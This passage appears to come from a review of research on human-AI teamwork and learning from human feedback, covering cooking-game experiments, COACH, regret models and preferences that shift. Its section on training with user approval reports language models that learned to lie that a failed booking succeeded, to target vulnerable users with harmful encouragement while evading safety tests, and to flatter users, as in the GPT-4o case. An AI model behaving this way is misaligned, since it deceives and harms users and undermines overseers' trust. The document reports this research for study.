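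In the other experiment, 58 people moved on from the table task to a new one, passing the robot in a corridor. Of those who had refused to adapt to the robot in the table task, 79% refused again. Some explained that they insisted because the robot had given way before. An agent that complies can therefore teach people that insisting works, a drawback the soup totals don't measure. Half of those who had adapted in the table task adapted again in the corridor, so adapting once did not mean that people would reliably do so again.

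### Learning to influence people

An agent can also make the better plan easier to choose. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to do this from recordings of people playing Overcooked together, without a simulator or a written model of the person.

In one task, a soup was worth double if the human partner delivered it. Nobody in the recordings had tried to make a partner deliver, but some players had left plates on counters, and others had picked up plates that happened to be nearby. The learning algorithm estimates the long-run value of each action, so it could combine these two behaviors. The agent learned to put a plate next to the person and fetch ingredients for the next soup. In one game, the person dropped the onion they were carrying and served the soup.

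In a second experiment, soups made only of tomatoes were worth double. This agent also estimated the person's current strategy from recent play. It learned to stand between them and the onions, and to return to its own work once the person appeared to be heading for the tomatoes.

Hong and colleagues tested the agents with 10 people, collecting 30 games of 400 steps for each method in each kitchen. The influencing agents earned higher rewards than agents that imitated the recordings. To check whether the influencing agents were just better at cooking, they paired the agents from the second experiment with a program that always fetched onions. All the methods did about equally well with this program, which is good evidence that the gain with people came from changes in what the people did. Rewards were also higher in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, but this is weaker evidence because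 every game starts with empty pots.

Learning from recordings of two people assumes that people react to an agent as they do to each other. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. The study used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other. With a human partner, the most common strategy was to copy the partner's last move, which 40% of people did, while 15% cooperated unconditionally. With an AI partner under the same communication rules, nobody copied the last move and 40% cooperated unconditionally. Cooks who share a payoff have no reason to betray each other, so the difference may be smaller in a kitchen.

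### Practising with partners who adapt

If people adapt, an agent could practise with partners that adapt too. But two agents learning together tend to develop the private conventions described above. Biswas and colleagues address this by training in layers. Level-0 agents follow fixed, hand-written policies. Level-1 agents learn to work with several of these, so they have to identify their partner and adapt to it. The program then freezes the level-1 agents and trains a level-2 agent with them. These partners respond to the level-2 agent's actions but can't develop private conventions with it.

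The level-1 and level-2 agents learned complementary habits. In the version where every partner could make every salad, level-1 agents waited to see what a fixed partner was making and committed second in 85.5% of episodes. Two such agents would wait for each other. The level-2 agent learned to commit first, which it did in 79.6% of episodes, and its partner usually followed. In a version where some partners couldn't make some salads, the level-2 agent picked up one ingredient and watched its partner's reaction before deciding.

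Five existing designs that had done well with fixed partners succeeded 35% to 56% of the time with new level-1 partners. With layered training, the same designs succeeded 68% to 92% of the time, and the researchers' own design improved from 63% to 82%. The choice of training partners therefore mattered at least as much as the design of the agent. However, the test favoured layered training because the same procedure produced both the training partners and the new ones.

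The study with 25 people is therefore more informative. Over the five episodes of a round, deliveries became more frequent with the layered agent but stayed flat with the strongest earlier method. People also rated the layered agent more adaptive, at 4.42 compared with 2.56. But any matching salad would do, so when this agent led, it was usually only choosing between equally good options.

### Who should adapt?

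One view is that a capable agent should follow the person, because the agent can easily change its policy, while the person has habits and perhaps reasons that the agent doesn't know about. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this view. In the study, 287 people each caught moving targets with two of five agents, one at a time, and then chose the one they preferred. One agent ignored what the person was doing, and people chose it in only 20% of its pairings when targets were scarce and 23% when they were plentiful. Another simply avoided the targets the person was going for, and people chose it in 65% and 62% of its pairings. Teams scored about as well with this agent, so deferring to the person barely affected performance.

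Mayer and colleagues' participants liked deference less when it wasted the agent's time. One agent went for the least valuable targets and left the best ones to the person. It was the most popular agent when targets were scarce, with 67%, but its share fell to 44% when they were plentiful. More importantly, none of the five agents tried to lead and then gave way. The unpopular agent resembles the robot that never gave way in the table task, and people who favour leading don't defend that robot either.

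They argue that the person's own goal may call for a different plan. A cook who prefers tomato soup but makes onion out of habit gains from an agent that holds out for tomato for a few rounds. The table experiment is the best evidence for this, because the adaptive robot brought more people to the better direction, and participants rated it no worse as a teammate than the robot that learned their preference. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) also reports better performance and similar trust across table carrying, passing in corridors and shared control of a robot arm. The agent in *ConventionPlay* (2026), which worked with artificial partners, tests whether its partner can manage a better convention before settling for a worse one. When some conventions had higher rewards than others, it gained 10% to 50% with partners who adapt and lost at most 5% with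 partners who don't.

But the people in the table experiment had little reason to resist. The researchers had tilted the table slightly at the start so that the worse direction looked closer, and a preference formed that way is presumably easy to give up. The researchers also knew which direction was better, whereas an agent that learns its reward from comparisons has only an estimate. Hong and colleagues warn that influencing people towards the wrong objective can leave them worse off.

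The soup table shows how sure the agent needs to be before it leads. Over 20 rounds with an $\alpha$ of 0.5, leading someone from onion to tomato scores 20 points more than complying. If the reward model ranks the two soups in the wrong order, the agent will instead lead a tomato cook to onion, and the team will score 144 instead of 200, a loss of 56. On average, leading beats complying only if the agent is right about the better soup at least 74% of the time. The agent can improve its odds by asking the person to compare a clip of two tomato cooks with a clip of two onion cooks. This takes a few seconds, while a failed round loses a whole soup.

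## What if the person's preferences depend on how the agent behaves?

An agent that gets a person to make tomato soup instead of onion soup changes what the person does, but not necessarily what they prefer, since they may have liked tomato better all along. Preferences can also depend on the agent, in three different ways. First, the person may have a fixed preference about what the two of them do together, so the best action for the agent depends on what else is going on. Second, the person's answers to comparisons may depend on how good the agent is at the time. Third, months of working with the agent may change what the person wants, and only this case raises a question that more data can't answer.

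### A fixed preference over joint behaviour

A cook may want the agent to bring onions while they stand at the pot and to stay out of the way while they carry hot soup. Their ranking of the agent's actions changes with what they are doing, but their preferences stay the same. The agent's behavior can affect the ranking in the same way. With the two-armed robot, someone might let the plate come close to their arm if it moves slowly but not if it moves fast.

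A reward model copes with all of this, and can keep its old labels, if its inputs include the state and both players' actions.

If the model leaves out the person's action, a fixed preference can look like a changing one. In the soup game, such a model can at best learn the average reward for each soup with the current partner. When a partner who made tomato soup 20% of the time starts making it 60% of the time, tomato's average reward overtakes onion's. The person seems to have stopped preferring onion soup, although only their cooking has changed. A similar problem arises when a preference depends on past events that the state doesn't record. If someone forgives one collision but not three in a row, the reward model has to count collisions.

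### Answers that depend on the agent's current policy

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green squares. They told each worker that the dog was already bad, alright or good at this, and for two rounds it behaved accordingly. In the third round, every dog took the alright route, which avoids the green squares but is longer than it needs to be. The workers rated each step from −50 to 50. For the first step of the third round, they gave these ratings:

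| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The same step earned praise from people who had seen worse and criticism from everyone else. MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than what the agent would normally do:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

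Here the values of the action and the state are calculated as if the agent otherwise follows its current policy $\pi$. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 0, 4 and 10. While the agent nearly always picks the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about 4. Once the agent nearly always picks the best action, the middle one has an advantage of about −6. The best action's advantage shrinks towards 0 as the agent adopts it, which could explain why trainers give less feedback as training goes on, though boredom could also explain this.

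The fit isn't perfect. When a dog repeats its usual alright route, the advantage is 0, but people gave the dog −18.3. They seem to have compared its behavior with what they wanted as well as with what it had been doing.

The learning rule that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, COACH, has no reward model. It applies each piece of feedback $f$ directly to the policy's adjustable parameters $w$:

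$$\Delta w = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a \mid s)$$

Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely, with $\alpha$ setting the step size. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the rule is a standard policy-gradient method and converges to a local optimum. One of the researchers used it to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to deep neural networks.

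TAMER, which treats key presses as fixed scores for actions, learned only three of the five behaviours. In one test, the trainer gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove off. The single reward was smaller than the earlier burst of rewards, so TAMER lowered the score for staying still until driving forward scored higher.

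When a person's preferences change with the agent's behaviour, old labels stop being comparable with new ones. The person may approve of an action in the first week and disapprove of it in the third, and a reward model fitted to both labels will give the action a value somewhere in between. COACH avoids this problem because it stores no labels, but it uses each judgement only once, whereas PEBBLE needs less feedback because it reuses all its past data.

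Comparisons should suffer less than ratings. If two clips start from the same state, the person judges both against the same current policy, and $V^\pi$ cancels out. But $Q^\pi$ still depends on what the agent will do next. Picking up an onion is better than picking up a dish only if the agent then finds the pot, so the preferred clip may change once it has learned where the pot is. MacGlashan and colleagues tested ratings, so their result doesn't show how often this happens with pairs. A program could find out cheaply by repeating a few old pairs later in training. Changed answers wouldn't prove that the agent's policy was responsible, though. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats shifts in the rater's own state as a separate source of bias. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference-based training of language models.)

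### Regret, and the partner it assumes

A person may also judge a clip by the quality of the decisions in it instead of the reward collected. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet, so it has lost no points. In the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape and loses a few points. The usual Bradley-Terry model, which adds up the reward within each clip, predicts that people will prefer the first, although most would surely prefer the second.

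Knox and colleagues replace the sum of rewards with regret, the amount by which the actions in a segment fall short of the best available:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The star means that the values assume optimal behaviour afterwards. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the probability of choosing the first segment, using the second segment's regret minus the first's instead of the difference in returns. An optimal segment has a regret of 0, even if bad luck leads to a poor result.

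Unlike comparisons of summed reward, comparisons based on regret can also reveal where zero lies on the reward scale. This matters in a task where the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, because adding 2 to every step's reward would make it best to avoid the goal forever. Regret changes when the best policy changes, and Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to identify a reward with the correct optimal policies.

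They then collected 1,812 answers from 50 people about a delivery van on a grid. The regret model had a loss of 0.57 on answers it hadn't seen, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. It typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of 57%, slightly better than the 54% from summed reward. Both models led to nearly optimal driving with all the answers, but the regret model did so more often with only a few dozen.

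Unlike COACH's advantage, regret doesn't depend on the agent's current policy. For a single agent, old answers therefore stay comparable as it improves. In a team, however, the best available action depends on what the partner does, so regret needs a reference partner. Consider a clip of two cooks making tomato soup and a clip of two cooks making onion, with payoffs of 10 and 8:

| Standard for the agent's choice | Regret, tomato clip | Regret, onion clip | Chance of choosing the tomato clip |
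|---|---|---|---|
| The best the team could do | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| The best reply to the partner's move in that clip | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| The best reply to someone who always makes onion | 8 | 0 | 0.03% |

The payoffs are the same in every row. A person who judges only whether the agent fitted in with its partner reveals nothing about which soup is better. A person who takes their own onion habit for granted seems to strongly dislike tomato soup. If their habit changes, the last row changes too, and old labels become misleading again, even though regret doesn't depend on the agent's current policy.

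Knox and colleagues suspect that training or the wording of the question can influence whether people judge decisions or outcomes. When the agent has a teammate, the question could also specify what the teammate is doing, for example, "Which clip would you rather see if you were making onion soup?"

### When the agent changes what the person wants

The models so far assume that the person's underlying wishes stay put. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. In their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, the person has a changeable state of mind $\theta$, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each $\theta$ comes with its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the agent's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the physical state:

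$$T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1} \mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

A single step can then have several values, depending on which of the person's states of mind we use to score it. If no policy is best under all of those states of mind, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

Take a cook who starts out valuing a month of tomato soup at 10 and a month of onion soup at 8. After three months of onion, they value tomato at 6 and onion at 12. Suppose they go along with whichever soup the agent makes, and compare two policies over a year:

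| Whose preferences score the whole year | Always tomato | Always onion |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at the start | 120 | 96 |
| The person's after three months of onion | 72 | 144 |

The initial self and the later self rank the two policies in opposite order. An agent that makes onion and one that makes tomato each produce a person who is satisfied with that choice, so asking the person at the end of the year doesn't settle which agent did better.

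Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. To apply them all to the kitchen, we assume that without the agent the person would make tomato soup alone at half the speed, and their tastes would stay the same.

| Objective | Preferences that score each month | Choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's in that month | Onion, 132 to 120 | Changing people can pay off |
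| Final reward | The person's at the end | Onion, 144 to 120 | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Tomato, 120 to 96 | Early preferences get locked in |
| Natural shifts reward | Those they would have had without the agent | Tomato, 120 to 96 | Natural development isn't always good |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's in that month, but the agent may not alter how they develop | Tomato | The agent may be able to do very little |
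| Myopic reward | The person's now, with no thought for later | Tomato | Some bad influence pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | Those the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Somebody has to decide |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Either | Often only inaction qualifies |

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which accepts a policy only if every possible self does at least as well with the agent as without it. Among those policies, it picks one for which no alternative is better for one self without being worse for another. Here, doing without the agent is worth 60 to the initial self and 36 to the later one, so always tomato and always onion both qualify. If the person could cook just as fast alone, the figures would be 120 and 72, and always onion would fail. In one of Carroll's examples, where an app can turn a user into a conspiracy theorist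 who then wants more conspiracy theories, the only policy that passes is doing nothing.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of planning horizon removes every incentive to influence people. A shorter horizon helps in the kitchen example, where onion overtakes tomato on real-time reward only after six months, so an agent that plans for less than that has no reason to change anyone's tastes. But a shorter horizon can encourage clickbait, which raises a reader's engagement today and puts them off the site later. A short-sighted system therefore uses it, while a far-sighted one may not.

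Fixing the reward at the start isn't neutral either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An agent that serves his initial preferences encourages him to become one, and then keeps him working as one after his preferences have changed.

The standard loop pools all its labels, so it may learn a reward that fits neither the person's earlier preferences nor their later ones. Suppose half the answers about a tomato clip and an onion clip come from before the change and half from after, and the values above are the returns in the Bradley-Terry formula. The person chooses tomato 88% of the time before the change and 0.2% after, or 44% overall. The fitted reward puts onion ahead by 0.23, which is close to indifference, although the person clearly preferred tomato before the change and onion after it.

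The change may still be good for the cook, who might otherwise never have enjoyed onion soup. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can also describe a situation in which the influence seems welcome, so the formal model alone can't determine whether the influence is legitimate.

### People who are still finding out what they like

Sometimes a person changes their answers because they've learned something about themselves. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a person who has several options and doesn't initially know how rewarding each one is. In every round, the person suggests an option, the robot chooses either that option or another, and the person experiences the result. The robot sees only the person's suggestions, never the reward.

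A robot that assumes people already know what they prefer will repeat the option they ask for most. This works when the assumption is true, but suppose a cook's first tomato soup was a bad batch and they've asked for onion ever since. The robot will keep making onion, and the cook will never find out that they prefer tomato. Chan and colleagues prove that if the person always picks whatever has seemed best so far, the person and robot can get stuck on the worse option permanently.

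They tested robots with simulated people who used five different learning strategies, over 50 rounds with four options. Robots that wrongly assumed the person already knew their own preferences did more harm than good in four of the five cases. A robot that knew the person was learning, and could either act or let them choose, first tried the options on the person's behalf, then watched what they chose, and finally stuck with the apparent favourite.

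The easiest people to help weren't always the best learners. One strategy repeats an option after a success and switches after a failure. It's a poor way to learn alone, but the robot can infer from every suggestion whether the last result was good. With the robot's help, this strategy lost 3.5 points relative to always picking the best option, close to the 3.2 that the best unassisted strategy lost. But the robot must know how the person learns, and some wrong guesses made things worse than no help. Chan and colleagues used no human participants, and their task has no changing state.

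An agent that learns from comparisons can't always tell whether a person has discovered what they like or been influenced by the agent. In either case, someone who used to prefer the tomato clip now prefers the onion one. An agent that resists every such change will protect people from manipulation, but it will also keep them from finding out what they like.

### Agents that train on people's approval

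Experiments with language models show what can happen when an agent can influence the feedback it is trained on. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, it played a therapist to users who wanted permission to do something harmful, and it learned to give them that permission.

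When only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the assistant also learned to identify them from details of their background and treat everyone else properly. Standard tests for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users when they need correcting, often showed no change.

These users were simulated, and the researchers had designed their feedback to be exploitable. In most of the settings, the assistant also learned to exploit the users' existing wishes or ignorance rather than changing what they wanted. It came closest to influencing their preferences when it nudged undecided users into a harmful act that they then enjoyed. Williams and colleagues note that paid annotators are harder to exploit individually, because the model usually knows nothing about them. A human teammate is more like a user, since the agent can watch them for hours before they judge it.

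OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with real users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The update flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Its training had included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked the model, and OpenAI released it. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

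Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a slight bias can grow. In the idealised form of training they analyse, the new policy multiplies the original probability of each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ by a factor that increases with its reward, then rescales:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of training. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim half the time, and annotators choose the agreeing response 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that 55% into a reward gap of 0.20. After training, the model agrees 73% of the time if $\beta$ is 5 and 88% if $\beta$ is 10. A model that starts out agreeing only 1% of the time rises to just 2.7% when $\beta$ is 5, so training changes a confident model's behavior much less.

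Researchers still disagree about how biased real labels are. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often the preferred response was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one. Overall, the difference was 10.6 and 8.6 percentage points in two well-known datasets and 1.5 in a third, and it was often largest where the user was right. They argue that this weakens the simple account that human feedback teaches flattery. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in one dataset and −2.3 in another. According to Shapira's analysis, even a small gap can matter after enough training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 models in which alignment tuning increased sycophancy, while scale and training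 for reasoning strengthened resistance to it.

Sycophancy is a change in the model. The best recent evidence of changes in people comes from *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Participants described an emotional experience in a five-minute text chat with either an AI or another participant, assigned at random. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. About 68% of the first group and 62% of the second had initially wanted the AI, so most of the gap came from people who talked to a human and became more willing to choose one. In a separate 28-day study with 981 people, daily chats with ChatGPT shifted preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

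Some of this may be people discovering what the AI is like, since they rated it as more supportive after trying it than they had expected. An agent can also affect someone without tailoring itself to them. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed 992 people who asked language models for advice over five days, and attributes several of the changes in how they interacted mainly to repeated exposure, not personalisation.

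### Limiting the influence

Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for responses that agree with the user by a penalty just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the example above, a penalty of 0.20 would hold the rate at 50%. This changes the trained model as little as possible, but it leaves the original sycophancy in place and requires the program to detect when the user is wrong. A preference for onion soup isn't wrong, so the penalty wouldn't apply to a response that agrees with it.

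Filtering the training data has had mixed results. Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove conversations in which the assistant behaved badly. This often helped, but the booking assistant stopped lying and learned to talk users out of their trips instead. Adding safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour and improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could make the behaviour harder to detect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative annotators and balancing the data so that agreement isn't favoured where correction is needed. That is sensible for factual questions, but someone still has to judge which cases need correction.

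OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release, and to give expert testers' impressions more weight even when trial users are happy. The last promise matters most, because users' approval was part of what had gone wrong. It also means overruling what people say they like, which is awkward for a method designed to learn their preferences.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. In the kitchen example, tomato's lead over onion goes from 2 to −6, a shift of 8. A limit of 1 per month would only slow the change from three months to eight, but a total limit of 2 would leave the cook indifferent at worst. But the designer has to measure the shift against what would have happened without the agent, which nobody observes. If the cook would have eaten onion soup anyway, their tastes would have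 changed without the agent. A limit also restricts good influence as much as bad.

Collecting fresh labels and discarding old ones helps keep the agent from acting on outdated preferences, which is a real problem. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on preferences that change over months of conversation, and all of them sometimes answered according to a preference the user had since dropped. But if the agent caused the change, the person's fresh labels will favor it, just as the onion lover will sincerely ask for more onion.

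Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people express preferences about changes in their own preferences. Before the first soup, the agent could ask whether the cook would mind coming to like onion better. Many people would happily agree to that but refuse to become conspiracy theorists, and none of the eight objectives captures this distinction directly. The cook's answer would still reflect their initial preferences, before they had eaten onion soup for three months.

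## What can a teammate reveal that an observer cannot?

An agent that only asks people what they want can learn only from their answers. If it works in a kitchen with a cook, it can also learn what the cook wants from the ingredients they pick up, the mistakes they correct and when they complain.

If ties are left out, the answer to a comparison carries at most one bit of information, and it takes a few seconds of the person's time. A human teammate's actions take no extra time, because the person would be cooking anyway. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes how researchers have treated more and more kinds of behaviour as evidence about a reward, including demonstrations, comparisons, and a person pushing the robot away or turning it off.

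But this evidence is harder to interpret than answers to comparisons, which people give in order to tell the agent something. A teammate who picks up a tomato may only be trying to make soup, without meaning to tell the agent anything.

### A game in which only one player knows the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard way to work out a goal from behaviour, assumes that a person is doing a task well and looks for a reward that would explain their actions. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out two flaws in using it to make robots helpful. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning may try to get coffee for itself instead of for the person. The second is that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach the robot, because an efficient person never stops to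 show it where the spare coffee is.

They therefore treat the situation as a game, which Bhambri and colleagues later narrowed into their Cooperation Game. In both versions, only the human knows the parameter $\theta$ that determines the shared reward. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of $\theta$. The human and the robot both see the state of the world and each other's actions. The reward has no term for teaching or learning, but the human has a reason to teach because a better-informed robot earns more reward for both of them.

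Games with private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player may need to reason about everything the other has seen. In this game, $\theta$ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some best pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's beliefs about $\theta$. Finding that pair is equivalent to solving a one-player problem with a partly hidden state. A kitchen with 1,000 states and two possible soups becomes a problem with 2,000 hidden states, which may still be hard but is much easier than the general case.

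Their example of teaching is about office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, and the robot starts by treating every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The person makes two items while the robot watches. Then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so that staples are very slightly better:

| The person makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
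|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

A person who ignores the robot makes two staples. The robot learns that staples are better but not by how much, so it makes 90 of them. If the person makes one of each item instead, they give up 0.02 at the start but gain 4.1 later. When the robot expects people to ignore it, the person does best to make one of each for any $\theta$ between about 0.446 and 0.554, although an expert working alone would do so only at exactly 0.5. People therefore have a reason to act differently from an expert working alone when the robot assumes it is watching one.

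Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea with simulated people on a grid where some areas were worth more than others. In the first half of each game, the simulated person drove the robot around. In the second half, the robot started from a random square and acted alone. The teaching path $\tau$ was the one that maximised

$$\phi(\tau)^\top\theta - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\rVert^2$$

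The first term is the reward collected along the path. The second penalizes any difference between the path's features, $\phi(\tau)$, and $\phi_\theta$, the average features the robot would expect from someone with that reward. $\eta$ sets how much teaching matters relative to collecting reward. Over 500 randomly chosen rewards, the robot did better after seeing teaching paths than after seeing expert ones. In the illustrated case, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about a second good area, while the teaching path visited both. The robot also learned best when it expected the person to be good but imperfect. If it expected perfection, many rewards would have led to the same path, so it couldn't tell them apart.

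No people took part, and the program worked out each teaching path from the robot's learning rule, which a real person wouldn't know. The best pair of policies also requires the two players to coordinate perfectly before the game starts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the human half of the team.

### What one ingredient reveals

Suppose a pot contains one tomato and needs two more ingredients. The person adds one, and then the agent adds the other. The person wants either a pure tomato soup or a tomato soup with one onion. The team gains a point for each added ingredient that fits the recipe and loses a point for each that doesn't.

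The agent starts out thinking that there is a 20% chance of tomato soup. The person adds a tomato. Someone who wants tomato soup would certainly do this. Someone who wants mixed soup can put in the tomato or the onion first, so we can assume that they start with the tomato half the time. Bayes' rule weights each possibility by how well it predicted the evidence:

$$P(\text{tomato soup} \mid \text{tomato}) = \frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = 0.33$$

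One tomato raises the probability that the person wants tomato soup from 20% to 33%. Mixed soup is still more likely, so the agent adds an onion. If the person adds an onion instead of a tomato, the agent rules out tomato soup and completes the mixed soup with a tomato. Someone who wants tomato soup therefore gets mixed soup whatever they do.

The numbers come from a block-building task in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026). The paper proves that the person is stuck in this way whenever the agent's initial probability for the harder goal is below one third. Assuming the person is more rational doesn't help, because both kinds of cook already behave perfectly rationally.

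An agent that expects to be taught interprets the same tomato differently, because it assumes that the person chose it with the agent's response in mind. Someone who wants mixed soup can make this clear by adding an onion, which nobody who wants tomato soup would do. The agent therefore takes a tomato to mean tomato soup, and the probability it assigns to tomato soup rises from 20% to 100%.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac derive in layers why someone who wants mixed soup would start with the onion. They begin with a person who cooks as if alone, then add an agent that interprets this cooking and sometimes makes mistakes. With their standard level of noise, that agent correctly completes a mixed soup 66% of the time after a tomato, which leaves it unsure, and 88% after an onion, which makes it certain. A person who thinks one step ahead therefore starts with the onion, and the final agent expects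 the person to think this way.

A teammate can also reveal what they want by waiting. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017), a simulated person wants soup, but the robot initially believes they want salad, which needs spinach. The person waits for a turn instead of adding spinach. A robot that expects teaching takes this as a sign that they want soup, while one that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning gets the recipe wrong. With four recipes and a fairly reliable simulated person, the pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time when the person taught and the robot expected teaching, compared with 46% for the ordinary method. With a very erratic person, the figures were 29% and 24%. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also reports higher values from teaching in a cooking task with three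 ingredients and various numbers of recipes.

These gains depend on both players giving each signal the same meaning. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing the blue button to ask for the blue object seems natural, but using it to ask for the red one would work just as well if both players expected it. A teaching signal is therefore a convention that a new partner may not share.

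### When the agent misreads the person

The soup example shows what happens when the agent's assumption about the person is wrong. If one person in five wants tomato soup, the average scores are:

| | Agent expects ordinary cooking | Agent expects teaching |
|---|---|---|
| **Person cooks as usual** | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| **Person teaches** | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The 1.2 comes from people who want mixed soup and happen to start with the tomato. The agent mistakes this for a message and adds another tomato.

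*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) proves that, in any game where the players share a payoff, an agent that mistakes ordinary play for teaching never does better than one that mistakes teaching for ordinary play. In the proof, an agent that expects ordinary play is by definition the best partner for someone who plays that way, so an agent that expects teaching can't do better with that person. If the person then starts teaching the agent that expects ordinary play, their shared payoff stays the same or rises, assuming that people's attempts to teach do no harm.

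Milli and Dragan then used recordings of 60 people moving around a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour either was safe or deducted points, which made eight possible rewards. One condition paid people only for their own points. In the other, people also earned whatever a second person scored after watching them, and they tended to visit several safe colours and walk over them repeatedly. The researchers ran two programs on the recordings, one designed to interpret ordinary play and one designed to interpret teaching, and checked how often each identified the true reward.

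The program that expected teaching did badly with people who weren't teaching, as the proof predicts. More surprisingly, it did no better than the other program with people who were trying to teach. Its accuracy was slightly lower, though not significantly. Its model of teaching fit only 70% of these people better than the model of ordinary play did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the program's accuracy fell to 90% but was still higher than the other program's, so the mixture explains only part of the result.

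A more accurate model of people may not solve the problem. Milli and Dragan replaced the teaching model with one that predicted people's actions much better, but the program's guesses about the reward didn't improve. A model can gain accuracy by predicting details that reveal nothing about the goal. In their example with nine observations, the better predictor of behaviour gives the true goals a joint probability of 12.5%, compared with 14.8% for the worse one.

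In the soup example, an agent that expects teaching does better on average only if more than half of people teach, so expecting ordinary behaviour looks safer with strangers. But an agent that expects ordinary behaviour gets its 1.6 by always making mixed soup, so the one person in five who wants tomato soup never gets it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that an agent that expects teaching is easier to steer, even if its model of the person is wrong, because it responds more strongly to what the person does.

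This is a good argument for caring about more than the average score, but it has less evidence behind it. Their guarantee requires a person who has a distinct signal for every goal, can send it without giving anything up, and reliably acts on very small advantages. They tested it in a two-goal simulation without people. Milli and Dragan used data from people, but those people couldn't see what the program had concluded. A teammate who sees the agent reaching for an onion can object, which should make either mistake less harmful.

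### Helping while still uncertain

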